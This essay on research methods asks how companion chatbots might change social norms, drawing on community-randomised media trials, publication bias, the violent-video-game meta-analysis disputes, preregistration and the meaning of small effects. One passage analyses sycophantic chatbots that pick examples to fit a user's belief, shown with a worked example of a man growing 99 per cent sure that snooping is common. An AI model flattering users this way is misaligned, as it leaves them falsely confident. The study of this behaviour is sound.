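observed difference = 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.12

If chatbot users pass their new norms on to pupils in the control group, a trial within one school would understate the effect on users and miss the change among everyone else. If the control group changed as much as the users, the trial would find no effect even though every pupil had changed. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If users began to sneer at others and this made the other pupils less tolerant of sneering, the gap between the groups would be wider than the change in the users.

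Most chatbot trials recruit strangers from all over a country, who are unlikely to influence one another, so the trials measure what happens to a user whose friends have mostly not changed. A boy who picks up a sneering joke from a chatbot may drop it if his classmates respond with an awkward silence. But if ten of them use the same chatbot and laugh, he learns that the joke is acceptable. A trial of scattered individuals will miss an effect that appears only when many people in a community use the same system.

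Researchers who study radio and television dramas have the same problem, and some of them have randomised whole communities instead.

### A radio soap opera in Rwanda

Paluck's Rwandan study, reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), was a trial of this kind. Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *New Dawn*, a soap opera about two feuding villages. The other community in each pair heard a soap opera about health. In each community, 40 adults gathered every month for a year to listen to four 20-minute episodes. *New Dawn* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the control communities not to listen and promised them cassettes afterwards. If some listened anyway, her results understate the effect of *New Dawn*.

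At the end, participants said how far they agreed with a list of statements. *New Dawn* had no clear effect on agreement with six of the seven relevant statements that Paluck classed as personal beliefs. On the seventh, its listeners became less confident that people can recover from trauma, contrary to the programme's message. But they differed from the control group on four of the five statements she classed as social norms. For example, someone with a 50 per cent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of listening to *New Dawn*.

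The wording of the interview statements complicates the usual summary that norms changed and beliefs did not. Most of the "norm" statements were about what the participant thought people should do, such as whether someone who disagrees should keep quiet, and so were closer to personal moral judgements than to perceived norms. Only one, "There is mistrust in my community", was about other people, and the two groups answered it much the same. Many of the "belief" statements concerned facts, such as whether mass violence builds up gradually. The interviews are therefore better evidence that a drama can change what people say one ought to do than that it can change perceived norms without changing moral judgements. The group discussions give the usual summary more support, because *New Dawn* listeners more often said that a mixed marriage sets an example for others (27 per cent of comments, against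 6 per cent in the control group).

Paluck also observed how people behaved. At a farewell party in each community, she gave the group a stereo and cassettes to share, and researchers took notes on the discussion. Most control communities agreed at once to hand everything to the local authority. Her team counted one dissenting opinion across the six control communities and seven across the six *New Dawn* ones. The totals for remarks about cooperation were the same. When the two counts are added together, the *New Dawn* community has the higher total in all six pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 64 (0.5⁶). That is fairly strong evidence of a difference, though it rests on a handful of remarks at one party in each community.

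*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera, 2019) describes the effects on behaviour in Rwanda as relatively weak, and suggests that radio may be less powerful than television or that the legacy of the genocide may be hard to shift. Paluck's analysis of the interviews adjusted for the grouping of people into communities, but the usual adjustment tends to understate uncertainty with as few as 12 groups.

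Everyone in the trial listened with neighbours, so they knew their neighbours had heard the same thing. Paluck thinks the programme's effect cannot be separated from the effect of hearing it in a group.

### Hearing it alone or in public

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tried to separate the effects of persuasion and common knowledge in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people. A programme can persuade people who hear it in private, but hearing it in public also creates common knowledge, meaning that people know their neighbours heard it and know that their neighbours know they heard it too. Hager, Kazakbaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, explain that this could matter because a woman who privately learns that most people reject a norm may still follow it if she thinks the others don't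 know this.

The programme was a 57-minute soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent. The village loudspeaker played it once, but hills blocked the sound from part of the village. Arias invited randomly chosen households within range to hear it together in a cafeteria. Randomly chosen households out of range received it on a CD and listened at home, with no hint that anyone else had a copy. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people. The table compares three groups with the 103 people who were out of range and had no CD.

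| How people could hear the programme | People surveyed | Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem (SD) | Signed a petition for a women's support group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the cafeteria | 96 | +0.63 | +16 |
| Loudspeaker only | 82 | +0.43 | +1 |
| CD at home | 59 | −0.14 | −3 |

Listeners repeatedly heard in the script that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. People who heard this in public apparently came to believe it, while people who heard it alone did not.

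However, the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so any other difference between the two parts of the village could look like an effect of publicity. Arias found that households in both parts had similar characteristics, and that the results held among people living within 300 metres of the town hall. The CD group was also small, and its estimate of −0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so private listening could have had a modest effect. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, although some people listened from outside or at home.

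One unwelcome result was that people invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic than the CD group about whether the next generation of men would treat women better (by 0.42 standard deviations). They were also somewhat more likely to say that violence against women happens in Quialana. Arias interprets this second answer as a greater willingness to describe abuse as violence, but it may also mean they now thought abuse was more common. The broadcast could have taught people both that their neighbours condemn this violence and that many of them commit it.

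Arias acknowledges that the public broadcast may have changed only what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Jensen and Oster acknowledge the same possibility about cable television in India.

### A television serial in Nigeria

The largest of these trials found little sign of a social route. Banerjee and colleagues studied *MTV Shuga*, a drama about young Nigerians and HIV, in 80 urban and suburban locations. They randomised locations because viewers in the same neighbourhood could easily have influenced one another. They invited people aged 18 to 25 to watch *Shuga* over two weekends in 54 locations, and a drama with no health message in the other 26. Of 5,166 participants, 4,986 answered a second survey about eight months later.

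*Shuga* doubled the share of people who used a voucher for an HIV test, raising it by 3.1 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues then looked for social effects in several ways:

- In half of the *Shuga* locations, they added a video about how other young viewers had reacted. It made no detectable difference.
- They offered half of the *Shuga* viewers tickets for up to two friends. This made no overall difference either, though only 47 per cent of those offered tickets brought anyone.
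- They surveyed friends of viewers who had not been invited themselves. The friends may have learned a little about HIV, but their attitudes and behaviour did not change.

*Shuga* changed some of the participants' estimates of what people in their community thought, but this did not explain why their own attitudes changed. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may care less about norms when a decision is as private as taking an HIV test. The viewers shown in the video were also strangers from other communities, whose opinions may not have mattered much to the participants.

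The same team's *Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence* (2019) examined a subplot of *Shuga* about a violent husband. Eight months later, men who were invited to watch *Shuga* were 21 per cent less likely than other men to say that forced sex or wife-beating is ever justified. Women's answers did not change, and the average effect for men and women together was not statistically significant, so the finding depends on analysing men separately. The men may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but this is less likely because only 8 per cent of *Shuga* viewers named violence in relationships as a main theme.

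The Nigerian results don't necessarily contradict the Mexican ones, because nobody in Nigeria watched alone. The team showed *Shuga* in halls that held about 100 people, so even viewers who saw no extra video and brought no friends knew that others had seen it. The trial tested whether additional social information mattered, not whether *Shuga* would have worked in private.

### What a private chatbot could do to a perceived norm

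Talking to a companion chatbot is more like listening to the CD than to the loudspeaker, and it is even more private because every user gets different replies. If the Mexican result holds more widely, chatbots may have little influence on what people think others approve of, unless users show one another their chats or a chatbot becomes well known for treating some conduct as normal.

But a chatbot that agrees with everyone could mislead each user separately. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this can happen even to someone who reasons well. The user tells the chatbot what he believes, and it offers examples chosen to fit that belief. If he takes them for a fair sample of the world, each one makes him more confident, although he has learned nothing.

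Suppose a man is 60 per cent sure that 70 per cent of men his age read their girlfriends' messages, and otherwise thinks the figure is 30 per cent. The chatbot describes five men who do. If he treats them as five men picked at random, each example multiplies his odds by 0.7/0.3:

new odds = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 104 to 1

He is now 99 per cent sure that snooping is common. If he had first suspected that it was rare, the same chatbot could have made him equally sure of that. A user who realises that the chatbot would agree with anything should learn nothing from its examples, so the size of the effect depends on how many users realise this.

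These possibilities predict different results:

| What the chatbot does | Personal judgements | Perceived norms | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades users in private | Shift towards the chatbot's view | Little direct change | Little change, unless users influence them |
| Makes each user's view seem common | May not change at first | Move towards each user's own view, so users disagree more about what is normal | Little change, unless users influence them |
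| Becomes a public signal of what is acceptable | May change later or not at all | Shift in the same direction for most people | Shift too, more so where use is common |

If a chatbot makes each user's view seem common, tolerant users will think tolerance is more common and strict users will think strictness is. The average estimate could stay the same, so researchers would have to compare each person's own judgement with their estimate of other people's. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this by also asking participants how many other people would take their side.

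### Randomising schools or towns

To detect a public route, researchers need to change chatbot use across a whole social group. A social media trial in Bradford, England, offers a model. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a clinical trials register, describes a plan to recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools and randomise 30 to 36 year groups. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it at night. The other pupils' app will only record their use. The main outcome is anxiety. The team aims to finish its analyses by mid-summer 2027, according to University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

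A chatbot version could limit companion apps instead, and ask every pupil how wrong certain acts are and how many pupils in their year would call them wrong. A year group suits this because its members know one another and probably care what the others think. The researchers would record who used companions before the trial, then compare non-users in the restricted year groups with non-users in the others. The limits would not affect non-users directly, so any difference between these two groups would be evidence of spillover. Pupils mix between years, which would make the difference smaller. Randomising whole schools would reduce the mixing but require many more schools.

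To test whether an effect depends on how many people use a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign year groups to have either a quarter or three-quarters of their companion users restricted, then choose those users at random. If the users who kept their chatbots were more tolerant of sneers when most other users in their year group had also kept theirs, widespread use would be part of the cause.

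A town-level trial would suit adults. A willing company could make its chatbot challenge contempt for women in randomly chosen towns and leave it unchanged in others, while researchers surveyed users and non-users in both. But if only one adult in fifty uses the product, few users will know one another, so the trial will be expensive and will mostly measure how the chatbot affects users individually.

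#### The price of randomising groups

People in the same school or town tend to resemble one another, so each additional person tells researchers less than a stranger would. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this resemblance. Kerry (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, defines it as the share of all the variation in scores that lies between groups:

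ICC = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

The design effect is the number by which researchers must multiply their sample to get the same precision as a trial that randomises individuals:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people in each group, or cluster. With 50 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.02:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

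A trial that would need 800 people if it randomised individuals therefore needs about 1,584 if it randomises clusters of 50, which means recruiting 32 clusters. Billot (2024) warns that ignoring the resemblance between people in the same cluster makes results look more certain than they are.

The ICC for norms could be much higher than 0.02, since people who share a norm will give similar answers. Kerry reports ICCs of 0.0036 for cholesterol among patients of the same medical practice and 0.019 for doctors' X-ray referrals. Paluck found little resemblance within her Rwandan communities, but pupils in the same year group could give very similar estimates of what that group approves of. At an ICC of 0.10, the design effect for clusters of 50 would be 5.9.

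Adding people to each cluster soon adds little information. At an ICC of 0.02, a year group can never provide more information than 50 unrelated people (1/0.02), however many pupils answer. A trial the size of the one in Bradford would have 125 to 150 pupils per year group, so its 4,500 pupils would provide about as much information as 1,100 to 1,300 unrelated people. Researchers with money for more interviews would therefore usually learn more by adding schools than by interviewing more pupils in each school.

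## Publication bias and flexible analysis

Few teams can afford a trial of whole schools, so most research on chatbots and norms will probably come from small studies. Publication bias can make a collection of small studies misleading even if every researcher is honest, because researchers are more likely to submit striking results than null ones, and journals are more likely to accept them.

### How bias turns a small effect into a large one

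Suppose a month with some chatbot makes people 0.10 standard deviations more tolerant of snooping on a partner, and many teams test this with 50 people in the chatbot group and 50 in the control group. Their estimates will scatter around 0.10 with a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 0.2. To be statistically significant, an estimate has to lie about 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.39. Only about 7 per cent of the teams will get one that large in the expected direction. On average, these estimates are 1.9 standard errors above the truth:

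0.10 + 1.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.48

If journals published only these results, readers would think the effect was nearly five times its real size. If the chatbot had no effect, 2.5 per cent of teams would still get a significant result in that direction, and those results would average 0.47. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the published average whether the chatbot had any effect.

Milder selection also inflates the published average. If journals published all of these significant results and one in ten of the others, the average would be 0.25. Nater and colleagues found almost the same average, 0.26, for misogynous media and hostility to women. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that bias produced their figure, but an average of that size doesn't by itself rule out a much smaller true effect.

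Large studies are much less affected. With 1,600 people per group, about 81 per cent of teams would get a significant result, and those results would average 0.11.

### The dispute over violent game experiments

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), a meta-analysis led by the psychologist Craig Anderson, pooled experiments, surveys and panel studies. In the experiments that his team rated as best practice, playing a violent game increased aggressive behaviour shortly afterwards, with an effect size of r = 0.21. They saw little sign of publication bias and reported that experiments with better methods produced larger effects.

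Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn objected in the same journal with *Much Ado About Nothing*, which argued that meta-analyses of the outcomes closest to serious aggression had found little, and that publication bias had inflated the evidence. Ferguson later pooled studies of children and adolescents in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, arguing that most researchers had tested college students, often with poorly standardised measures. He found a correlation with aggression of about 0.06.

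In 2017, Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the data Anderson's team had collected. They began with a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot plotted by its effect and its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel is empty.

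The funnel plot of the best-practice experiments was nearly empty on one side. The best-practice rating had excluded almost all the non-significant results, so the "better" experiments may have shown larger effects because selection among them was stronger. Their sample sizes were also too small to explain so many significant results. An experiment needs about 140 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting Anderson's estimate of r = 0.21 with a one-tailed test, and four in five of these experiments had fewer. Even if that estimate was right, many more of them should have had non-significant results.

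The corrected estimates depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Short-term effect on aggressive behaviour (r) | The same effect as d |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| p-curve | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Range that Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder thought plausible | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.30 |

Trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies to the empty side of the funnel until the two sides match. The p-curve method uses only the significant results. If there is a real effect, many of their p-values should be far below 0.05. If there is no effect, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. In these experiments, they were spread fairly evenly.

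#### Drawing a line to an infinitely large study

Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder also used two regressions known as PET and PEESE. Both fit a line through the published effects and extend it to an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero. The height of the line at that point, a, is the corrected estimate:

PET: published effect = a + b × standard error

PEESE: published effect = a + b × (standard error)²

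The invented chatbot studies show how the two methods behave. If journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, a line through the average small study and the average large one gives:

| True effect (d) | Published average, 50 per group | Published average, 1,600 per group | PET estimate | PEESE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

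Researchers usually start with PET, which is accurate when there is no effect but underestimates a real one. If PET detects an effect, they switch to PEESE, which estimates real effects accurately but shows an effect where none exists. With a few dozen noisy studies, PET can easily give the wrong answer about whether there is an effect.

#### The reply

In *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) conceded that selective publishing had harmed knowledge of the subject but argued that it had exaggerated the effects only modestly. They removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies and fitted a selection model, among other checks. Many of the resulting estimates were close to the original.

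A selection model uses the probability that journals publish each kind of result to estimate what the full set of studies would have shown. Kepes and colleagues assumed these probabilities in advance instead of estimating them from the data. In the invented example with a published average of 0.25, correctly assuming that journals publish one in ten of the weaker results would recover the true effect of 0.10, while assuming that they publish half would give 0.21. So the reply is reassuring only if selection was about as mild as Kepes and colleagues assumed.

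The methods disagree even more when the true effect differs from study to study, as it surely does across different games and players. Researchers who expect a strong effect may recruit fewer people because they think they need fewer. Small studies would then show larger effects even without any bias, and PET and PEESE would wrongly correct for this pattern, making their estimates too low. P-curve tends to estimate too high, because studies with the largest true effects are the most likely to reach significance. A selection model can allow for variation in the true effect, but it needs many studies to separate that variation from selection.

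#### Common ground, and its limits

In 2019, the statisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried to reconcile the rival meta-analyses by examining how the true effects were distributed, as well as whether their average differed from zero. For example, if the true effects average r = 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.06, about 91 per cent of them are above zero, but only 2 per cent exceed 0.20. Mathur and VanderWeele concluded that the results of all the meta-analyses were consistent, and that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little.

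*Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* objects that this treats all the meta-analyses as equally sound. The objection has merit, because if bias accounted for the whole average of 0.08 in the example, only half of the true effects would be above zero. The agreement therefore depends on the corrections that the two sides dispute.

Most of the studies share a flaw that no correction can remove, which is that violent games are often also more competitive or more frustrating than the games researchers compare them with. Hilgard et al. (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, examined violence and difficulty separately in a new experiment and found that neither affected aggressive behaviour. New experiments of this kind are more useful than another reanalysis of the old ones. After correction, the old experiments suggest an effect somewhere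 between zero and modest, a range that both sides can accept and that therefore does little to settle their disagreement.

### Many analyses of one data set

A team can publish every study it runs and still mislead readers by choosing which analyses to report. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) give an example in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, describing three papers that used the same large survey of young people in Singapore. The first paper combined three questions into a single score for violent gaming. The second used four questions, two of them new, and split them into a violent and a non-violent score. The third returned to a single score, made from four unspecified questions. Each choice may have been reasonable, but readers can't know how many others the researchers tried.

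A specification curve deals with this by reporting every defensible analysis. Researchers list the choices they could have made, run all the combinations and plot the results from lowest to highest. A chatbot survey with three measures of exposure, four measures of norms, five sets of controls and two ways of handling missing answers would give 120 results. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* uses the method because researchers have several similar scales for gaming disorder and no obvious reason to prefer one.

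The best-known example is Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's study of technology use and well-being, which used surveys of about 350,000 people. According to *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, they found a small negative association. It explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). In a later panel study, *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) called the effects of social media "small at best" and found that they depended on the method of analysis.

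Critics reply that researchers' choices can remove an association as well as produce one. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* objects that several studies with small estimates counted television as technology, although it is less strongly linked to well-being than digital media are. Some also adjusted for things that technology use may change, such as exercise or attitudes to school.

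Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, list six decisions that they say shrank the association in another paper by Orben and Przybylski, based on time diaries. One was using only a linear correlation, which can miss harm concentrated among the heaviest users. They point out that heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users. Such a difference is compatible with a small correlation. If a tenth of teenagers are heavy users, and 20 per cent of them are depressed compared with 10 per cent of the rest, the correlation is only about 0.10.

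Critics are right that a specification curve gives a poor analysis the same weight as a good one. A researcher who includes 100 analyses of total screen time and 20 of violent role-play will get a median that mostly reflects screen time. Researchers can use the curve to find out which choices affect the result, but they still have to argue about which choices are right.

#### The latest round

In a 2026 dispute over violent games, both sides analysed the same public data. David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel had followed Czech adolescents for two years and found little evidence that violent games made them more aggressive or less empathetic. Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman reanalysed the data and called that conclusion unwarranted.

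Participants had named up to three games. The original team scored each person by the most violent one, while Teng and Bushman preferred to combine the games' average violence with playing time. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) tested alternative scores in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. Using a correctly calculated average changed the statistical significance of 4 of about 105 estimates, and using Teng and Bushman's version changed 9. Lacko and colleagues concede that their findings are not fully robust, but say that no version consistently supported the theory that violent games cause aggression.

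Lacko and colleagues also found apparent errors in the scores of their critics, Teng and Bushman. One participant's games had ratings of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's file gave 4. Lacko and colleagues could spot the discrepancy because both data files were public, but they could not find out why it occurred because Teng and Bushman had not shared the code that produced their scores.

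### Deciding before the data arrive

Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers file a dated plan first. In a registered report, experts also review the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so neither the researchers nor the editor can choose what to publish based on the result.

Przybylski and Weinstein used this format to survey 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15. A coder looked up the official European ratings of the games they played, and parents or carers rated the adolescents' aggressive behaviour. The planned analysis found essentially no link between time spent on violent games and aggression (r = 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10).

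The same data could have supported other headline findings. Adolescents who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games had higher aggression ratings (r = 0.25). Przybylski and Weinstein say they might have built a paper on this correlation if they had not committed to a plan. Those who had played any violent game had lower ratings (r = −0.15). These are simple correlations, without the controls in the planned analysis.

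Preregistration kept the researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the result, but the analysis they planned may still have been the wrong one. The simple correlation between time on violent games and aggression was 0.08, and it fell to 0.01 after they adjusted for gender and for the adolescents' own reports of their anger, hostility and aggression. If violent games make adolescents more aggressive, they will presumably report more aggression themselves, so this adjustment could remove a real effect.

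#### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) tested long-term play with an experiment, though not a registered report. They randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely played games to two months of the violent game Grand Theft Auto V, two months of the peaceful life simulation The Sims 3, or no game. Players in both game groups averaged more than 30 hours. The tests are unusually relevant to norms because they included measures of moral disengagement (the excuses people make for harmful conduct) and belief in myths about rape.

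Kühn and colleagues ran 208 tests, four comparisons for each of 52 outcomes. About ten would be significant by chance, so they set a much stricter threshold. They found no significant changes right after the two months or two months later, and called this strong evidence against harmful effects in adults.

That is too strong, because only 25 people finished in the violent game group and 24 in the Sims group. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.8 at the usual threshold, or about d = 1.3 at the stricter one. Comparing each person's scores before and after improves on this, but not enough to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2. Belief that women lie about rape rose by 0.8 points in the violent game group and fell by 1.1 points in the Sims group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Presenting that one result out of 208 as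 a finding would be the mistake that the strict threshold prevents. But a trial too small to distinguish a gap of that size from chance can't establish that there is no effect.

Other null results have the same weakness. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?*, examined game studies that claimed to find no effect and found that the strength of their evidence varied widely. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), on the other side of the dispute, make a similar point in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, writing that some studies will miss the effect if it is not typically large. That is correct, but it also means that people who believe in the effect should worry if a literature of small studies contains hardly any null results.

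### What researchers believe, and who pays them

Researchers' opinions can influence which questions they ask and which results they doubt. Segev, Rovner and colleagues (2016), in *Possible Biases of Researchers' Attitudes Toward Video Games*, classified 1,927 medical and life science papers on video games. They judged 42 per cent to be negative towards games, 42 per cent positive and the rest neutral. Negative papers were more common in paediatrics and in journals with high citation rates, and positive papers were more common in rehabilitation.

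This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. Rehabilitation researchers study whether games help patients recover their balance, while paediatricians study whether games harm children, and both groups' conclusions may be correct. Segev and colleagues also judged attitudes partly by how researchers interpreted their results, so a paper could count as negative simply because its authors had found harm.

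Both sides of the dispute over violent media have a position to defend. *Consensus on Media Violence Effects* holds that experts agree that violent media harm children. Markey and Ferguson (2017) blame a moral panic for distorting research in *Teaching us to fear*, an excerpt from a book whose subtitle calls the war on violent games wrong. Opponents can still be useful critics. Patrick Markey and Malte Elson noticed irregularities in a study by Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman that reported that a violent shooting game improved players' aim with a realistic gun. The journal *Communication Research* retracted the study in 2017 because the original records were unavailable and nobody could check the data. The study was about marksmanship, so its retraction has little bearing on whether games cause aggression.

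Researchers' funding does not always match their side of the debate either. The CV of Anderson, the best-known researcher on the harm side, lists an equipment grant from Nintendo in 1990–1991. One old grant does not show whether Nintendo influenced Anderson's research, and it did not make Anderson an ally of the industry.

Financial interests are a more serious concern in chatbot research because companies also control the product and the logs. A company can test a warmer or more agreeable chatbot on millions of users, measure whatever it likes and publish only the tests that suit it. The unpublished tests are a greater risk than papers with company co-authors, which can still report unflattering results, as the trial by Fang and colleagues with OpenAI did. Campaign groups have the opposite incentive, since a report that found no harm would do little for their cause.

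### How the chatbot studies compare

Preregistration is already fairly common in chatbot experiments, but many of the findings that attract attention are ones researchers had not planned to test.

| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| People feel surer they were right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than to a critical one (Cheng and colleagues) | Preregistered experiments |
| A sycophantic chatbot does not make users blame the other person more than a neutral one does (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Preregistered experiment |
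| Three weeks of Replika do not change social health (Guingrich and Graziano) | Preregistered analysis, but a small trial |
| Two weeks without AI reduce loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | Preregistered, but with a different main analysis, which the team disclosed |
| Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot make social life less satisfying (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Exploratory measure |
| More social use of chatbots precedes more isolation (Folk and Dunn) | Exploratory analysis |
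| People who use ChatGPT more fare worse (Fang and colleagues) | Correlation within a trial that did not assign the amount of use |

"Less satisfying" in the title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper refers to the exploratory measure. Exploratory findings are often true, and researchers would learn little without them, but another team should test them on new participants before anyone treats them as established. None of the findings in the table concerns contempt for women or what users think other people approve of. There are so few studies on those questions that funnel plots or selection models would be useless.

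Journalists also select which findings to report. The headline on Hedrih's article mentions only the measure of loneliness on which Folk and Dunn found a harmful association. In the research on games and sexism, PsyPost covered the survey that found a link, while TechRaptor, a site for gamers, covered the study that found none. If 20 teams each test a chatbot that has no effect on norms, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets a significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a team that does is the most likely to make the news.

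#### What a register would change

Medical researchers list trials in public registers before the trials begin, as the Bradford social media trial's team has done. Psychologists who preregister often use services that let them keep a plan private, so a study they abandon may leave no public record. A public register of chatbot trials would list each trial from the start, including its main outcome, sample size, funder, chatbot version and whether a company can veto publication.

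Readers could then count the missing results. Suppose the register lists 200 trials with 50 people per group, and journals have published only the significant findings of harm. The average published effect would be about 0.48 if the true effect were 0.10 and 0.47 if it were zero, but journals would have published about 14 trials in the first case and only 5 in the second. Readers who know how many trials were started can therefore distinguish the two cases better than they could from the average alone.

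Registration alone would not make anyone report a null result. Journals could refuse to publish trials that were not on the register, as leading medical journals do, and funders could hold back the last payment until a team posts its findings. Companies would be harder to influence because they don't need journals or grants. Regulators could require them to register any test that measures how a chatbot affects users' attitudes or relationships, and to post the results within a year.

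## How large an effect would matter, and how large a study would find it

A public register would show how many chatbot trials had found nothing, but researchers would still disagree about how small an effect has to be before it stops mattering. They will probably face that question, because the pooled correlations are about 0.1 for television and lower for violent games over months or years, and chatbots may have effects of a similar size. (For effects this small, d is about twice r when the two groups are equal in size.)

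### The case for small effects

In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated how closely a baseball player's skill is related to the result of a single turn at bat. The correlation was only 0.056, which surprised him, since teams pay millions of dollars more for better batters. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain that a typical player bats about 550 times in a season, so small advantages add up. By a standard formula, skill and the season's batting average correlate at about 0.8:

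√(550 × 0.056² / (1 + 549 × 0.056²)) ≈ 0.8

Funder and Ozer argue that the same holds for ordinary life, where someone with 20 social encounters a day has 550 in less than a month. Small effects can also add up across people. Funder and Ozer cite a calculation that aspirin's correlation of 0.03 with avoiding heart attacks meant 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people.

Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow took the argument further in 2021, calling small effects an indispensable foundation for psychology and comparing them to the small effects of single genes. Primbs et al. (2022) reject the comparison and warn that the argument could become a "blanket justification" for any small effect. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues found some evidence that this was happening: 31 of the 48 papers citing Götz's team did so to defend the importance of an effect,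 and none considered any argument against the importance of the effect it had observed.

Baseball is also an unusually favourable example, because luck cancels out over 550 turns at bat while skill stays the same, and every hit stays on the record. A man's view of women isn't a running total of his conversations, and the other influences on it, such as his friends and his father, don't cancel out like luck. If those influences are as steady as the chatbot's, the chatbot will explain no more of the differences between people after a year than after a day. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) shows with a statistical illustration that small departures from Abelson's assumptions can greatly change the long-term effect, which may end up smaller than the effect on a single occasion.

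Funder and Ozer offer a good partial answer, which is that an effect's consequences can add up even when the effect stays the same size. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance that a man says something contemptuous in any one conversation from 2 to 2.2 per cent, and the chance never rises further. If he has 20 conversations a day, the people around him will hear about 15 more such remarks a year (7,300 × 0.002), on top of the 146 they would have heard anyway.

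### The case for ignoring them

Sceptics doubt that such effects exist. In *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'* (2021), Ferguson and Heene picked 29 variables from two large surveys that had little or no theoretical connection to aggression. They correlated 15 with delinquency and 14 with conduct problems. Many of these background correlations, which psychologists call crud, were statistically significant, and some approached or exceeded 0.10. Ferguson and Heene recommend that researchers not count correlations below r = 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

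Drummond and colleagues used the same cut-off for violent games, although one reviewer wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. Drummond and colleagues also point out that Funder and Ozer's argument assumes a reliable estimate, and say that research on violent games has not provided one. Funder and Ozer accept the general point, writing that small effects are more likely to be nothing but artefacts and that an experimenter's expectations alone could produce a correlation of 0.08.

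The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ferguson and Heene show that a small correlation is hard to trust, not that a real effect of that size would be harmless. Their evidence also comes from surveys, where many characteristics are correlated for unmeasured reasons. Randomisation removes this confounding, but not demand effects or uneven dropout. A correlation of 0.05 in a survey of 100,000 chatbot users would therefore be weak evidence of what chatbots do, because a larger sample reduces random error but not confounding. An effect of d = 0.10 in a large randomised trial, with a disguised outcome and few dropouts, would be worth taking seriously.

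Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who says that a small effect will grow to name the process that makes it grow and explain why habituation or resistance won't cancel it. Anyone who dismisses the effect should likewise name what would keep it small and explain why the processes that could make it grow won't prevail. This is a more modest demand than a cut-off, and the arguments about population and repetition can both be set out this way.

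### A small shift in a large population

Suppose tolerance of coercion follows a bell curve, and that people more than two standard deviations above the average are the ones likely to act on it. They make up 2.28 per cent of the population. If chatbots shift everyone up by 0.10 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.9 standard deviations above the new average, and 2.87 per cent of people are beyond it. Among a million users, that is about 6,000 more people, an increase of about a quarter. A shift of the same size towards less tolerance would leave about 4,900 fewer people beyond the threshold.

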